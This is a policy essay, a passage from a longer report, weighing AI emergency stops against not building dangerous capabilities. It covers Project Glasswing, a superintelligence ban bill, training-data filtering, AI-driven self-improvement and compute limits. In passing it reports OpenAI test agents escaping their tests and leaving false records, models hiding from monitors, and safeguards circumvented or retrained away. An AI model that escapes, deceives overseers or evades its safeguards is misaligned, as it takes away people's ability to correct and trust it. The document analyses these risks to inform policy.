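All of these safeguards need staff. Rasser reports that CAISI has roughly 30 people and has received about $30 million since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. A properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year, by one estimate. Rasser wants Congress to fund it directly, because an agency funded by industry fees might be reluctant to offend the companies that pay them. With its present staff, the centre might manage one 72-hour review, but if two alarming reports arrived in the same week, it could have to choose which to investigate first.

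## The argument for not building the most dangerous capabilities

Better laws, more staff and regular drills would all make emergency stops more reliable. Supporters of non-development doubt that stops could ever become reliable enough for the worst dangers. Their case has four premises:

1. Some capabilities could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
2. Emergency stops fail too often to protect people from such a catastrophe.
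3. Once a capability exists, it spreads and people come to depend on it, so stopping it gets harder.
4. The world can do without these capabilities at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, it is wiser not to build these capabilities than to build them and keep a switch ready. Nobody has made the argument in exactly this form, and the people who supplied its parts disagree about some of them. Joy wrote *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, while he was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Bostrom, covers dangerous inventions in general. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit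 that campaigns on AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

### Catastrophes that nobody could reverse

Joy thought the new technologies differed from earlier weapons because they could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a self-copying machine can keep multiplying after its maker loses control of it. He also feared that a small group could misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information.

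Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and settling problems between states. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

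To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Almost everyone would refuse, but among billions of people, a few hundred would probably do it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, enough to ruin most large cities. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom regards this as luck, since physicists could find this out only by doing the research.

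Catastrophe could also come by accident. In 1954 American physicists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, and 8 million at most. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other, and the bomb released 15 million. A decade earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If it could have, and they had missed this through a similar error, the first nuclear test in 1945 would have ended human history.

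Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, writing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They argue that developers can't choose an AI's aims precisely, because they train it instead of designing it part by part, and that a superintelligence with different aims would have the means and a reason to get rid of people. The argument for not building the most dangerous capabilities doesn't require nearly that much certainty, since a one percent chance would be enough for most people to take its first premise seriously.

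Critics answer that all of this is speculative. No AI system has caused anything close to devastation on Bostrom's scale, and some earlier warnings look mistaken. Joy feared that runaway molecular assemblers, tiny machines that build things atom by atom, could destroy all life on Earth. He thought assemblers were quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one. His other main forecast, that computers would be powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030, has held up much better.

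Supporters can admit most of this, because their premise is only that some capabilities could cause such a catastrophe. Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems right, but it doesn't identify any particular invention as a black ball. Someone who wants to prohibit a capability should be able to describe how it would lead to disaster, as a biologist could for a virus that spreads like measles and kills most of the people it infects. Without a requirement like this, the argument would justify prohibiting almost anything new.

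### How often emergency stops would fail

Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors detect 90 percent of the emergencies that would otherwise end in catastrophe, the people in charge decide in time to stop in 70 percent of the detected cases, and 80 percent of those stops succeed. Emergency stops would then avert about half of these catastrophes (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.5), even though each step works most of the time.

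These numbers aren't especially pessimistic. The earlier example of a shutdown order with five practical steps had a success rate of only 59 percent. Assuming a timely decision in 70 percent of cases may also be optimistic, since OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in both May and June before the Hugging Face break-in and let the testing continue.

Averting half of all disasters would be a great achievement. But a successful stop doesn't remove the capability, which may cause another emergency next year. If each emergency is independent of the others, the chance of getting through all of them falls quickly:

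| Number of emergencies | Invented numbers above | Each part works 95% of the time | Each part works 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 86% | 97% |
| 2 | 25% | 74% | 94% |
| 3 | 13% | 63% | 91% |
| 5 | 3% | 46% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 21% | 74% |

To have a 90 percent chance of getting through ten emergencies, the whole process would have to work about 99 percent of the time. Few human institutions are that reliable at something they rarely do.

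The table depends heavily on the assumption that the outcomes of different emergencies are independent. The 50 percent might instead reflect uncertainty about whether emergency stops work at all. If they either always work or never work, with equal probability, the chance of getting through ten emergencies is still 50 percent, and a first success would show that they always work. The truth is probably between these two cases. Nobody knows how many such emergencies to expect, and other safeguards might keep the number close to zero. However, failures within a single emergency are likely to be correlated, because a model that can hide from its monitors can probably also mislead the officials who have to decide.

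Joy was just as pessimistic about defences built to work after something had gone wrong. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous ones. Joy objected that nothing could prevent it from attacking living things by mistake, and that such defences would be at least as dangerous as the threat. Releasing one AI to hunt another has much the same problem.

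Many engineers would expect the success rate to improve with practice. Early aircraft crashed often, but investigators learned from the crashes, and flying became one of the safest ways to travel. AI companies can learn the same way, as OpenAI did when it adopted its 30-minute rule after the Hugging Face incident. On this view, poor early safeguards are not enough reason to give up a technology, since the same reasoning would have ruled out aviation in 1910.

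That is a good objection for dangers that first appear in a small form, but not for a disaster that leaves nobody able to learn from it. The physicists could correct their lithium calculation after Castle Bravo, but they couldn't have corrected a mistake about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to superintelligence. They argue that developers can practise on systems too weak to overpower them, but have to succeed on the first try with one that is strong enough. How much the practice would help depends on whether strong systems fail in the same ways as weak ones. If they do, developers could learn most of what they need from ten years of minor incidents, but that experience could make them overconfident if stronger systems learn to hide the faults that weaker ones displayed.

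### Spread and dependence

People can copy ideas freely, unlike uranium, which has to be mined. As Joy put it, "Once they are out, they are out." Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," making the same point about inventions in general.

Open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are public, show how fast this can happen with AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading ones in July 2026 and found that their hacking skills matched those of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

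Joy illustrated the danger of dependence with a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called the bombings criminally insane but saw some merit in this one passage. Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became too complicated to run without them and turning them off "would amount to suicide". He didn't expect people to hand over power deliberately or machines to seize it.

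Even a much milder dependence would make emergency stops hard to justify. In the earlier example, a stop was worth ordering if the chance of disaster exceeded 2 percent. Suppose that after three years hospitals and banks rely on the model, so stopping it does four times as much harm, and copies have spread so widely that a stop has only a 10 percent chance of working, down from 50. An official would then need the chance of disaster to exceed 40 percent before ordering a stop, even though the danger itself hadn't changed.

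Developers who build a dangerous capability may be able to slow both processes by limiting who can use it. Anthropic tried this in April 2026.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

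Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, calls this a "differential access program". The aim was to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

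Comparable models followed within weeks. AISI measures hacking ability partly with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, completed it in three of ten.

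On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. It also said that Anthropic had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release such abilities to everyone, and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with the safeguards that Amazon's researchers soon got around. For the nine weeks before that release, only selected organisations could use an Anthropic model of this class.

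By late July, four publicly available closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' testing bodies. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release as an open-weight model, completed the attack once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. But its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

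Some people concluded that the restriction had been pointless. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported on two studies suggesting that small open models could reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because explaining a known flaw is easier than discovering it, and building a working attack is harder still. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen tests, most of them on building attacks, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Uren (2026) gave a better reason for doubt in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reading a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody could keep these abilities from people who would misuse them any longer.

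The episode supports the third premise, but in a way that weakens the case for non-development. Mythos Preview's capabilities spread because other companies built similar models, not because someone leaked its weights. OpenAI's model was nearly ready when Anthropic announced its own. If Anthropic alone had declined to build Mythos Preview, attackers would have had to wait only slightly longer for a comparable tool, and defenders would have lost their head start.

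Restricted access works best when defenders can fix what the capability threatens within a few months. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight. But if a model could design a new pandemic virus, a few months' warning would be far less useful, because developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes much longer.

### What the world would give up

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and ...", and strong public support. Its signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter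 about AI safety.

The signers don't agree on how strict the proposal is. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in a 2023 letter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The statement allows both readings because it doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The prohibition might end in five years or never, so its drawbacks are very hard to estimate.

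Many signers think little would be lost without superintelligence because narrower AI tools could provide most of the benefits. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and recommends controllable tools instead. The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence", which goes well beyond that result because people can want some regulation without opposing the race.

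Useful tools may be harder to separate from dangerous abilities than these signers suggest. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in programming and reasoning, which also make a model useful for designing medicines or running a business. A developer that wanted to leave out the hacking skill might have to leave out many of these useful abilities too. This matters less for a prohibition on superintelligence, which could set the limit above the level of today's models, but people would lose more if the limit were closer to the abilities they already use.

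Bostrom accepts only a narrow version of the fourth premise. It can make sense to give up a few especially dangerous lines of research, such as enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. But Bostrom considers giving up technological progress altogether "exceedingly unpromising", and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom recommends slowing other dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Even a delay can be useful if it gives defenders time to prepare.

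The breadth of the prohibition therefore matters. If governments had responded to Joy's essay by halting all genetic engineering, they might have prevented an engineered plague, but the world would have faced Covid-19 without most of its vaccines. Joy wanted something more limited. His main worry about genetic engineering was a deliberate or accidental plague, and he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing.

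Defenders would also lose a way to find flaws in their own software. By June, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious ones, most of which would probably still be there if nobody had built such a model. Anthropic was by then extending access to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

But without models that can find software flaws, attackers would also have trouble finding them. The OpenBSD flaw went 27 years without causing a known disaster, largely because so few people had the skill to find it. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws is now the slowest part of the work, so a model that finds thousands more may help attackers sooner than defenders. The defensive case for building a dangerous capability is therefore strong only if attackers would soon get it anyway, as was clearly true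 of hacking in 2026.

Delay could also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If a very advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths by speeding up medical research, which is only a guess, each year of delay would result in 6 million additional deaths.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people. On these numbers, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300. Lowering the chance by a full percentage point would justify a delay of about 13 years. Someone who puts the whole danger at one in a million should therefore reject even a week's delay, but someone who puts it at 10 percent should accept a long one if it would help. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for waiting.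 It also assumes that people would use the time to make the technology safer, since otherwise the delay would only postpone the danger.

Another objection is that researchers can't make advanced AI safe without advanced AI to study. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to a model's weights, and a weak model may not display the faults of a strong one. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

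Researchers already have plenty to study, though. Nobody can yet reliably stop today's agents from breaking out of their tests, and researchers don't seem to need a more dangerous model to work on that. Building one just for research also creates the danger that not building it is meant to avoid, as the escape of OpenAI's test agents showed. The objection is more convincing near the end of a long pause, when researchers might have learned all they could from existing models and need a slightly stronger one to make progress.

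### Comparing the risks

Not building a dangerous capability might be worse than building it with emergency stops, even if those stops fail half the time. A developer that holds back gives up the capability's benefits, and somebody else may build it anyway with fewer precautions. The decision depends on whether the risk that remains with emergency stops in place is greater than the lost benefits plus the risk from other developers.

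The table makes the comparison for a careful developer, again with invented numbers:

| | The developer builds it, with emergency stops | The developer doesn't build it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the capability exists | 100% | 40%, because a rival may build it |
| Chance that it then causes an otherwise catastrophic emergency | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that stops fail to avert the catastrophe | 50% | 75%, because the rival is less careful |
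| Remaining risk of catastrophe | 5% | 3% |

Not building lowers the risk by two percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, that saves an expected 160 million lives, as many as would be lost in nearly 27 years of the medical delay described above. With these numbers, not building is the better choice unless it means giving up enormous benefits.

Small changes in these assumptions can reverse the answer. Holding back would increase the danger if the rival's chance of building the capability were above about 67 percent instead of 40. It would also increase the danger if the careful developer's emergency stops averted 95 percent of disasters, because building would then leave a risk of only 0.5 percent. The reliability of emergency stops and the behaviour of rivals therefore matter more than a precise estimate of the benefits.

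Joy's critics thought rivals would make restraint useless. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the technologies Joy warned about were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic". Bostrom shows how fear of rivals could sway even people who accept the danger. In his example, the physicists of the Manhattan Project find a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and need ten more years to be sure. They would want the whole world to wait, but they might test the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first.

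The comparison in the table makes this reasoning look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the careful developer's model would replace the rival's, when often both would exist. If the rival has a 40 percent chance of building the capability whatever the careful developer does, the rival's 3 points of risk belong in both columns, and holding back removes roughly the full 5 points. "Somebody else will build it" is therefore a good reason to go first only if going first makes the rival's version less dangerous. Project Glasswing is a plausible example, since its partners could repair their software before other companies released similar models. For a capability that offers no such protection, a second developer adds a second source of danger and may encourage a third developer by showing that it can be built.

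A joint decision not to build would achieve much more than one company's restraint. If the rival also held back, the risk in the example would fall to zero instead of 3 percent, and no careful developer would fear being overtaken. That is why the signers of the Statement on Superintelligence ask for a prohibition that applies to everyone.

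## Which capabilities would be left unbuilt

A prohibition that applies to everyone has to specify what developers may not build. Lawmakers could define the limit by a level of general ability, a specific hazard, a method of developing AI, or an amount of computing.

| Basis of the line | What a developer may not do | Clear case | Borderline case | A way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Build AI that exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks | A system that outperforms the best experts in every field | A model that beats most lawyers and programmers but can't run a small shop | Connect several specialised systems that each stay below the line |
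| Specific hazard | Build AI that can do a named dangerous thing | A model that designs more contagious viruses | A model so good at repairing software that it can also attack it | Supply the missing knowledge after training |
| Process | Let AI design its successors with little or no human input | A system that plans and runs its successor's training while nobody checks | Engineers approve AI-written changes they barely have time to read | Have a person formally sign off each step |
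| Input | Use more than a set amount of computing in training | A training run ten times over the limit | A run just under the limit, followed by months of further training | Find methods that need less computing |

Before a training run begins, a developer can calculate whether it will exceed a compute limit, but the developer may not learn whether the model has a banned capability until the run is over. It could therefore break a capability ban by accident, and the model's weights would already exist when it found out.

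### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on September 23, 2026, whose main criterion is general ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

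The human-performance test is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. It covers AI that only matches people, doesn't require the AI to match them on most tasks, and doesn't specify which people. Leading models already write, translate and program at least as well as a typical adult, and those tasks arguably make up a broad range.

Read literally, the test would probably cover AI that companies already sell. That would be drastic, because the ban is permanent and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

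The sponsors don't seem to want the permanent ban to cover every advanced model. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders' office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is a higher standard than matching it. The bill would also pause advanced AI temporarily and then let companies release it with federal approval, which would make little sense if the permanent ban already covered all of it.

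A judge would probably take all this into account. But a company deciding whether to start a training run can't ask a judge beforehand, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to follow. The sponsors could fix most of this vagueness by requiring a system to exceed the best human experts and by listing the kinds of task that count. Somebody would still have to measure whether a system met that standard, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

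The disempowerment test is better aimed, since it describes the danger itself. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Evaluators would have to infer it from skills such as hacking and deception, so their finding would be more a forecast than a measurement. The answer would also depend on what the system could access, because a model connected to military networks can do things that the same model can't do on an isolated server. "Undermining" is also vague, since an influence campaign might undermine a government, and today's models can already write the material for one.

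Roll Call also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The deception criterion might cover existing models even more easily than the main definition. OpenAI's agents left false records of their work during the Hugging Face attack, and almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie for a character in a story. The weapons criterion is much better, because specialists can test for it and most people would agree that it matters.

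### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The bill would pause development of advanced AI short of superintelligence until a new cabinet-level department, advised by a board of experts, had written safety rules and set up a way to review models. After that, developers would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public.

The pause has no fixed end, so its length would depend on politics. A new department can take years to build, and one without money or a confirmed secretary might never finish its rules. An administration that disliked the pause would be tempted to write weak rules in a few weeks and declare the pause over. This is a realistic worry, since President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The law could set minimum standards for the rules and a date on which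 Congress must vote again if the department hasn't produced any.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them. These penalties avoid a weakness of Congressman Ted Lieu's bill, whose fines a very profitable company could afford to pay. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. But an AI engineer, unlike someone building a bomb, might cross the line unknowingly because a model turned out better than expected. The summary refers to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, which suggests that intent would matter, but the law should say so plainly.

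Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said in a personal capacity that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Like Lieu's bill, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, if it hasn't passed.

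### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers would give up much less under a ban on a specific hazard. They could build a model that is excellent at medicine, law and programming, as long as it couldn't, for example, design a more contagious virus. One way to comply is selective non-development, which means leaving hazardous material out of training so that the model never learns it.

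Developers more often let a model learn the dangerous material along with everything else and then train it to refuse dangerous requests. Users keep finding ways around the refusals, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. Dangerous knowledge is harder to get from a model that never learned it.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried selective non-development with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. The Kimi launch post describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training covered hundreds of fields and improved the model in every one.

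*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability also improved, although nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

To see how much difference this made, Moonshot compared the model with a version trained without the removal. Both had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with its normal protections switched on. They received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to get their own code running on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results alongside Moonshot's figures for two other open-weight models:

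| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the score would have been about 57 points higher than Kimi K3's. The removal prevented 9.5 points of that increase, or one-sixth. This would make little difference to an attacker who can choose among many flaws.

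Moonshot might have done better by filtering its training data from the start. It removed material only from the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned. Still, most of the new hacking skill seems to have come from learning to program well, because someone who understands a program well enough to repair it usually has a good idea of how to break it.

Moonshot's principle, as Maier describes it, is that open weights shouldn't extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. The company says K3.1 Pro is still weaker at hacking than closed models released three or more months earlier. It also argues that defenders can use open models to check old code that rarely gets a security review. The principle is a reasonable way to give defenders a head start, but it only requires closed models to go first. If they keep improving, the hacking skill that Moonshot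 allows in its own models will rise too.

### Filtering biological data

Filtering has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. These models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones but did about as well on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given other kinds of protection after training.

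The method had a serious limit, though. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it into a prompt, so an agent with internet access might look up what its developer had left out. The largest filtered model also had only 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many, and a model that large might work out some of the missing facts from related ones.

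Evo 2, a model released in 2025, was trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained the model further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. The model recovered some of the missing ability, including on viruses outside the 110. Many such genomes are in public databases, so a capable team could repeat this without stealing anything.

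Filtering training data probably works better against dangerous facts than dangerous skills. Making a biological weapon depends partly on details that relatively few documents contain, and a developer can remove those documents. Hacking depends much more on general skill, as Mythos Preview showed, so a ban on large-scale hacking ability might amount to a limit on programming ability.

For now, pathogen design looks like the best candidate for a short list of capabilities to leave unbuilt. A vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software patch, and leaving out the most dangerous biology seems to do little harm to a model's other capabilities. This may change as models get better at working things out for themselves. Some medical research needs the same knowledge, so governments would have to decide whether to let a few secure laboratories train models on it.

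### AI that improves AI

A ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit a way of developing AI, whatever the resulting model can do. The fear is that AI systems could improve their successors faster than people can check them, and so gain every other prohibited capability before anyone notices. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The phrase "without human oversight" is difficult to apply, because AI already does a good deal of the research at Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, under some oversight.

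METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined how far this had gone. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research.

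The estimate could be too high. Progress may not have doubled on messier tasks that software can't grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent increase look larger. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers. That is sensible if the danger is a race, but it means the public has to trust METR's account without seeing that evidence.

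METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon. So in October 2026 Anthropic was a borderline case of recursive self-improvement. A law would have to specify whether such a case was permitted, and Anthropic's experience with its own threshold suggests that this would be hard.

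Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that a private version of the report called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

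On November 10, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Anthropic deserves some credit for not waiting until the evidence was conclusive. But the company wrote the threshold, held the evidence and decided when to announce the result. Meeting the threshold also didn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop, because its policy no longer contains a general duty to pause.

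*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks in late November, citing concerns about self-improvement. A longer delay would conflict with its business plan. In Mowshowitz's reading of its October filing, the company makes recursive self-improvement the core of that plan and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals without it.

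### How a law might define the process

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A legislature could limit how much of the research AI does, but a company could manipulate the figure by having people approve work they don't understand. If agents proposed 500 changes a day and one engineer reviewed them all in eight hours, the engineer would formally make every decision but spend less than a minute on each.

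In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. They point out that the simplest definition of that work, everything an AI company does, would be almost impossible to evade but would also restrict safety research and the service customers pay for. They therefore exempt some kinds of work. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss a dangerous one. California's proposed cap on self-improvement would need a similar definition.

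Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a simpler rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, a developer would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. An inspector could check a date much more easily than the quality of oversight. The rule would slow self-improvement without preventing it. If each generation of models took 100 days and nothing could proceed during a 30-day wait, progress would slow by a little under a quarter. Companies would argue about which models advance the frontier.

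### Limits on computing

A limit on computing avoids most of these arguments because it is a single number. To decide which developers have extra duties, California's vetoed 2024 bill used a threshold of 10^26 operations (simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers), and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. A government could instead prohibit any training run above such a threshold.

Kaplan's article, published on December 4, 2026, makes such a ban look much weaker. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan as saying that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. A ban at California's 2024 threshold would therefore have allowed most of them. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

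If the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four. A fixed limit on computing would soon stop protecting anyone, and a limit that fell fast enough to keep up would eventually apply to universities and small companies.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on tracking computing. Another user replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, which may have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, a computing limit could still catch the most dangerous models for a while, but the same improvements in method would gradually allow models with those abilities to be trained below the limit.

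In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss instead. This measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Better algorithms reduce loss just as more computing does, so developers couldn't use them to evade the limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought the measure "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

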